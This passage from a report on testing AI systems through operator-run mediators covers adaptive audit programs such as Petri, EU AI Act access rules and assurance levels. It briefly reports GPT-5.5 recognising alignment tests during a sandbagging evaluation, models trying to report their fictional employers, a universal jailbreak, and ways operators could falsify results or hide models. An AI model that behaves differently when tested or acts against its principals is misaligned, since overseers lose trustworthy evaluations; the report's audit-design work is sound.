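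Ajarra and Basu use a similar method against operators that falsify answers. Their program asks about several similar applicants and takes the most common response. In one experiment on the COMPAS data, the operator could falsify each response with a probability of up to 40%, but the error in the estimated gap rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points. The method requires the system to treat similar applicants similarly, and it fails if the operator can falsify half or more of the responses.

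An adaptive program can also make some tampering easier to detect. If the regulator fixes the program's random numbers in advance, it can feed the logged scores into its own copy and check whether the copy chooses the same queries. If a technician changed an early score after the run, the later queries in the log might no longer follow from it. This check wouldn't reveal that the program ran on the wrong scorer or that someone altered the program before the run. Detecting those problems would require technical proof, such as an attestation.

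### Automated auditors for language models

Programs that automatically adapt a test to earlier answers are already in regular use for language models. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. From a researcher's short description of a situation to test, an auditor model invents a user and a setting and starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor bases each new message on the target's replies. It can also simulate tools for the target to use, or go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

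Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation describes a full audit as more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, which typically takes a few hours. If an employee had to relay each message between the tester and the target, and each turn took two working days, the audit would take up to 60 working days even with all the conversations running at once.

Petri would be fairly easy to hand over to an operator. It runs on Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models, and the user chooses the target by changing one setting. An operator that already uses Inspect could start the tester's audit with a single command and return logs that the tester can open in Inspect. According to Anthropic, version 3.0 of Petri separates the auditor and the target into components that users can adjust independently. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the target's real system prompt (its standing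 instructions) and the software that surrounds it in actual use. Operators have both, but outsiders often don't, so running a program on the operator's side might test the target more realistically than using an API.

The operator can also keep its own safeguards from interrupting the audit. Meridian Labs warns that companies may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) left out 32 of Petri's 181 scenarios, some because they set off content filters.

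The two sides also have to agree on which model acts as the auditor. If it is the operator's own model, the operator supplies both the auditor and the target. If it is a competitor's model, the target's replies may go to the competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on the operator's machines would avoid both problems, but it might be a weaker auditor. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral, but each audit still needs a suitable auditor model.

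Small changes in the settings can alter the findings. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data, scoring how concerning their behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. With up to 30 turns per conversation, the version trained on unfiltered data scored 0.13 points worse than the original model, and a version trained on data filtered by a new method scored 0.09 points worse. With up to 10 turns, the order reversed, with the unfiltered version 0.26 points worse and the filtered one 0.31. These differences are small, but a mediator who shortened the conversations to save money could have changed which version looked better. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* changed another setting, stopping the auditor from going back to try other approaches, because this made the results easier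 to measure. A tester who asked only for "a Petri audit" could therefore get any of several different tests.

An adaptive search can also produce a fixed test. For *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), an auditor model held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several trained models, adapting its prompts to bring out an unwanted trait. The researchers kept the 50 prompts per model that drew the most concerning replies, pooled them and ran the pool on every model. A mediator could easily have run the pooled prompts. In the credit test, the regulator could search this year's scorer once and give the lender the worst pairs as a fixed test for every later version. This would show whether the lender had fixed the known problems, but a new version could have weaknesses that the old search did not find.

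### When the search stops

A search that finds nothing within its limit may have missed something. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig say that testers need a rule for when to stop, such as a time limit or a maximum number of attempts. With a mediator, a limit on attempts, such as 100,000 queries, is safer because the speed of the server doesn't affect it. If the program stops after four hours and the lender runs it on a slow server, it will try fewer applications and probably find smaller gaps.

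OpenAI gives similar advice about agents in its May 2026 playbook. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, performance was still rising at the largest token budget. OpenAI concludes that testers should report such a score as performance under that budget, not as the model's limit. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts could still be dangerous if attackers can afford that many.

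The harness also affects how well a model performs. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier material so that the important parts stayed available. A tester who hands over a program with a simpler harness could therefore underestimate the model. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. Changing the testing framework can also make results harder to compare. When METR switched to Inspect, it reported the change and retested the models.

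### What the tester gives up

A program can adapt only in ways its author planned for. Anthropic acknowledges that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits what Petri can find, and it recommends reading the transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores. Petri adapted within each conversation, but Anthropic's researchers decided what to investigate next. When they saw several models try to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations the models worked for, they varied the scenario to find out why. For instance, they gave the model less freedom to act or made the supposed wrongdoing harmless. Some models still tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets.

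Skilled people may also find weaknesses that a prepared program would miss. According to OpenAI's playbook, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. It got the model to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. It isn't known whether an automated search would have found this attack, but a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no such attack existed.

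Scores can mislead if nobody reads the full record. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead the developer to block its release. The model answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo's review of the model's reasoning found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was in an alignment test. If a program had returned only the scores, the tester would have had no reason to doubt the result. The tester therefore needs the transcripts too, even though they reveal more about the operator's system.

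Debugging is also harder through a mediator. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists faults that evaluators encounter even with direct access, including errors that appear only after hours of running and servers that time out on very large, slow models. Developers may also introduce new reasoning settings without warning, which can break a test's assumptions. The regulator can catch simple mistakes beforehand by running its program on a mock scorer that accepts the same form and returns invented scores, but this won't reproduce every fault in the real scorer. If five bugs appear one after another and each takes a two-day round to fix, the test loses ten working days. The lender's engineers could fix them faster, but they would be editing the code that tests their own employer.

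Handing over the program also reveals more of the tester's method than a file of queries does, because the code shows how the search works and what counts as a failure. The lender has good reason to read the code first, since running an outsider's program on its network is a security risk. AISI wants to share enough for companies to trust its results without revealing its full methods. That would be difficult if companies could read its code. Secure hardware can hide some of the code, but the operator would still want assurance that the hidden parts are safe.

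Even a secret program becomes less useful if the model learns to recognise its tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced changes to make such recognition less likely, along with 70 new scenarios, three months after the first release. A regulator that left a program with a lender for years would also need to update it, especially if the lender could practise on it between audits.

The tester can recover some of what it loses by using several rounds. In each round, the program runs its thousands of queries, people read the results, and the regulator sends a revised program. Five rounds would take ten working days. The search within each round would be fully automatic, but between rounds the regulator could follow up on surprises, such as a cluster of self-employed applicants with large gaps. This is slower than direct access but much faster than passing along every query by hand.

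If two days per round is still too long, the regulator could send someone to the lender's office to watch the program run and correct it on the spot. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site access to help evaluators investigate unexpected findings. In METR's assessment at Anthropic, one person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI was harder because it involved so much material that the evaluators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

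## What laws and current testing agreements provide for

A tester needs the operator's consent or a legal right to query a system that isn't open to the public. EU law now gives officials that right for large AI models, but it offers much less to someone who wants to test a lender's credit scorer. Most other testing before release, by governments and private evaluators, depends on agreements with developers.

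### The European Commission's power to query AI models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, which enforces those rules, may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered isn't enough to tell whether the developer complies with the Act, or when it is investigating risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that doesn't provide access risks a fine.

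Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include not only an API but also the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, and the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. That should rule out the usage limits that leave some outside evaluators with too few answers. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so there has been little time to see how well it works.

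Developers often want to log what testers do, while testers want to keep their questions secret. In its own evaluations, the Commission can have the developer turn off any logs that could track its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. It couldn't get the same protection if it tested through an internal mediator.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't forbid mediation. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover a test program that the developer runs on its own machines, or a test inside secure hardware. Access must also be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that a short fixed test doesn't justify handing over its weights. It would be harder to argue against API access, which the Act mentions explicitly.

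The Commission's powers also help its testers check whether they are reaching the real system. Its decision must specify which components it wants to access. If these include the hosting infrastructure, testers can look for evidence that the model they are querying is the one that serves customers. With only an API, they will have the same difficulty as any other tester in finding out which system it connects to.

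When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer's employee could hardly count as independent under these rules. The rules could also cause difficulties for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, because much of their experience comes from testing models under agreements with developers. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which helps because the Frontier Model Forum believes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

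The experts must protect the developer's business secrets, and the rules on their appointment give them no right to publish. If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings. By contrast, OpenAI's contracts require its outside testers to get the company's approval for what they publish. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

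### Testing a credit scorer under the AI Act

Credit scoring falls under a different part of the Act, Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI. *Article 43* as enacted in 2024 (European Commission text) has providers of most of these systems assess their own compliance. The procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an outside organisation designated to assess whether products meet EU rules. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that these are currently the only Annex III systems that notified bodies assess.

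For a lender that builds its own scorer, this is a weaker check than mediated testing, because the lender both writes and runs the test. The duty doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems take effect, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess credit scorers if it concludes that self-assessment isn't working well enough and that there are enough notified bodies to take over.

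The procedure for notified bodies shows how EU lawmakers rank the ways of testing. Under *Annex VII* in the European Commission's text, the body starts with the provider's technical documentation. It can then require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, "the notified body shall itself directly carry out adequate tests". It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after "all other reasonable means" of checking have proved insufficient.

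The second step comes close to mediated testing. If the procedure applied to the lender, a notified body could ask it to run the 1,000 pairs and return the scores. But the body runs its own tests only when it is dissatisfied, and a mediator who has altered the scores will usually have made them look satisfactory. In the earlier example, changing 20 of the 2,000 scores turned a fail into a pass, and nothing in the file would have given the body a reason to run the test itself.

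Annex VII also leaves unclear how the body is supposed to run its own tests before it has a right to the model. Most likely, it can query the system through an ordinary interface at that stage, and the last-resort right to the model concerns its inner workings. But the annex mentions APIs only as a way to reach the provider's data sets.

Once a system is certified, the notified body can run additional tests during periodic audits, without having to find problems with the provider's tests first. It can also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. The provider chooses its notified body but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another, which makes it harder to apply to several and choose the most lenient. The body sends its decision and reasons to the provider, but Annex VII does not require it to publish the test results.

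An equality body that suspects a lender of sex bias can also use *Article 77*. The European Commission's text of the article, as enacted, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request a high-risk system's documentation. Digital Austria's government guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes equal treatment among the areas these bodies cover. If the documents don't show whether the lender broke the law, the equality body can ask the national market surveillance authority to have the lender's scoring system tested "through technical means". The authority must involve the equality body closely, and the equality body must keep what it learns confidential.

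Article 77 doesn't specify who sends the queries. The market surveillance authority could submit the 2,000 applications itself, acting as an intermediary between the equality body and the scorer that doesn't work for the lender. It could also ask the lender's technician to run them. The equality body should therefore use its right to close involvement to ask that the authority submit the applications itself, or at least to ask to watch the run.

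### The Code of Practice and three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers testing by private evaluators. Developers that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues quote it. The European Union says such codes have limited legal effect, although developers can rely on a code the authorities have assessed as adequate.

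The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, though it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If each round through a mediator takes two working days, 20 days allow ten rounds, while the week that evaluators had for some recent models allows only two. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model so much during those 20 days that the version evaluators tested no longer resembles the one released.

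To make "appropriate" more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query several versions, including one that answers harmful requests; read the model's reasoning; turn filters on and off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
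| AL2 | Train the model on their own data; change how it chooses tokens; see token probabilities and the filters' responses | Settings used in deployment, detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Read and change the model's internal calculations; examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

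They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as release decisions that depend on the results. They think companies could clearly offer AL2 already. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had been able to use AL3's internal methods on a closed model.

Token probabilities show what a higher level adds. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 65% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers could ask 100 times and still have a standard error of

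√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.048,

or almost 5 percentage points. An evaluator who sees the probability of each token can read the 65% from a single response, provided the model answers in one word without reasoning first. A short test can therefore yield more with deeper access.

Mediated testing doesn't fit neatly into these levels, which measure how deeply a tester can examine a model. That depth depends only partly on who operates the model. For an unreleased model, mediated testing gives more than no access, because the tester sees real outputs, but less than AL1, because the tester can't query the model or turn its filters on or off. A cooperative mediator could make up much of the difference by running the file on several versions, with and without filters, and returning the model's reasoning. It could also return token probabilities, which belong to AL2.

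Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code as requiring at least AL1, which they read as including black-box access before release. If they are right, a developer can't satisfy the Code with a mediator alone. They concede that the wording is open to interpretation, and their reading is not binding on others.

People can define the same labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but put the model's raw reasoning and its system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An agreement that promises "AL1 access" should therefore list what the evaluators will get.

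### Agreements with government institutes and private evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, and CAISI now also checks foreign rivals' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

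These institutes have had more than ordinary query access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both of them several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with filter scores, details of how the safeguards fit together and lists of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count this as AL2. Voluntary agreements can provide deep access, but a developer that dislikes the terms can opt out, unlike under Article 92.

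Private evaluators also send their own queries. OpenAI has given outside laboratories early versions of its models, and those testing for hacking and biological risks could use versions with and without safeguards. The GPT-5 tests included deception, laboratory planning and how well the model works on its own over long periods. By default, OpenAI offers access to models that are ready for use or that it intends to make public, and it gives more access only when an evaluation requires it. The company must also approve publication.

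A tester who queries a model directly may still have to take the developer's word for other things. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful because a contradiction would have been a warning that one side had tested badly, but METR had only OpenAI's assurance that there was none.

OpenAI also invites specialists to try the model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel worked through their own biological scenarios with a version that answers harmful requests, then rated how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. A mediator would suit this poorly because the specialists judge each answer before choosing the next question. Although they query the model directly, OpenAI decides how much weight to give their ratings when judging whether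 the model is safe.

The Frontier Model Forum groups outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Others apply the assessor's own methods or attack the safeguards. A third group supplies expertise the developer lacks, for example when biologists design a test for the developer's staff to use.

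| Type of assessment | What the assessor needs | Could a mediator run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the developer's tests | A nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules | Yes, though errors in the developer's set-up may recur |
| Reviewing methods or reasoning | Documents and test results | No queries needed |
| Applying the assessor's own methods | A representative model, perhaps one with limited safety training | Yes, if the test is fixed |
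| Attacking the safeguards | A model with its safeguards on, and a list of known weaknesses | Only as a program, or over several rounds |
| Designing tests for the developer | Knowledge of the system and its risks | Yes, the developer normally runs them |

The Forum's report doesn't distinguish between direct testing and testing through a mediator, so the answers about mediators go beyond it. The Forum allows people inside the company to carry out assessments that use an independent method, as long as they are sufficiently independent of the teams that test and protect the model. This stretches the idea of an outside assessment a long way, because an employee in another department may well ask better questions than the original team but still has the same employer. The Forum also advises developers to share only the minimum information an assessment needs, while Charnock and colleagues argue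 for giving evaluators more than they usually get.

### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how far other people can rely on an audit, whereas levels of access describe what a tester can do. The AALs apply to companies as well as individual models, and the estimates of when each would be feasible date from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | Typical checks | Feasible |
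|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks on safeguards | Already |
| AAL-2 | At least months | Partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Repeating some of the company's tests, comparing the audited model with the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
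| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers | Hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depend on significant investment beginning soon, and AAL-2 also needs money to protect secrets and standardise methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

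An ordinary mediated test falls short of AAL-1 because the tester has no API access, but it involves a similar amount of trust. Auditors at AAL-1 take most of what the company tells them at face value, and their tests can't detect intentional concealment. A tester who accepts a mediator's file trusts the company in much the same way, but also takes the test results themselves on trust.

AAL-2 is harder to reconcile with an unchecked mediator because it requires auditors to base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered directly. A mediated run could contribute to an AAL-2 audit if the auditors watched it or repeated enough of it. They would also compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to guard against a mediator or API serving the wrong version.

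A mediator who supplies a hardware attestation uses one of the tools of AAL-4, but that doesn't raise the audit to AAL-4, because the attestation covers only one run of one program. In an AAL-4 audit, which covers the whole company, the auditors would also destructively test samples of the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power.

### Models that never leave the company

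These arrangements work best when a developer plans to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may be unaware of internal deployments by default, and an AAL-1 audit of a public model reveals little about them. If a developer keeps its strongest models for its own use, outside testers may therefore not know to ask for access, whether through an API or a mediator.

One way to find undisclosed models is to check how a company used its computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips running all year, and its disclosed models account for 70,000. The auditors would ask what the other 30,000 were doing. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed experiments or poor record-keeping, but a large training run would be hard to hide from someone with complete records. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that auditors will be able to detect most undisclosed major training runs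 at AAL-3, if the records are good enough.

Current agreements are less suited to testing unreleased models. By default, OpenAI doesn't offer access to models it doesn't plan to release, though it can make exceptions. The confidentiality exemption covers research on publicly available versions, so it can't apply to a model that stays inside the company.

The Commission's right to the same level of access as an employee would be valuable where only employees use a model. But Article 92 doesn't settle whether the Commission can demand access to such a model. That depends on how the rest of the Act defines the Act's scope. Even if the Commission has that right, it would have to know which model to ask for.
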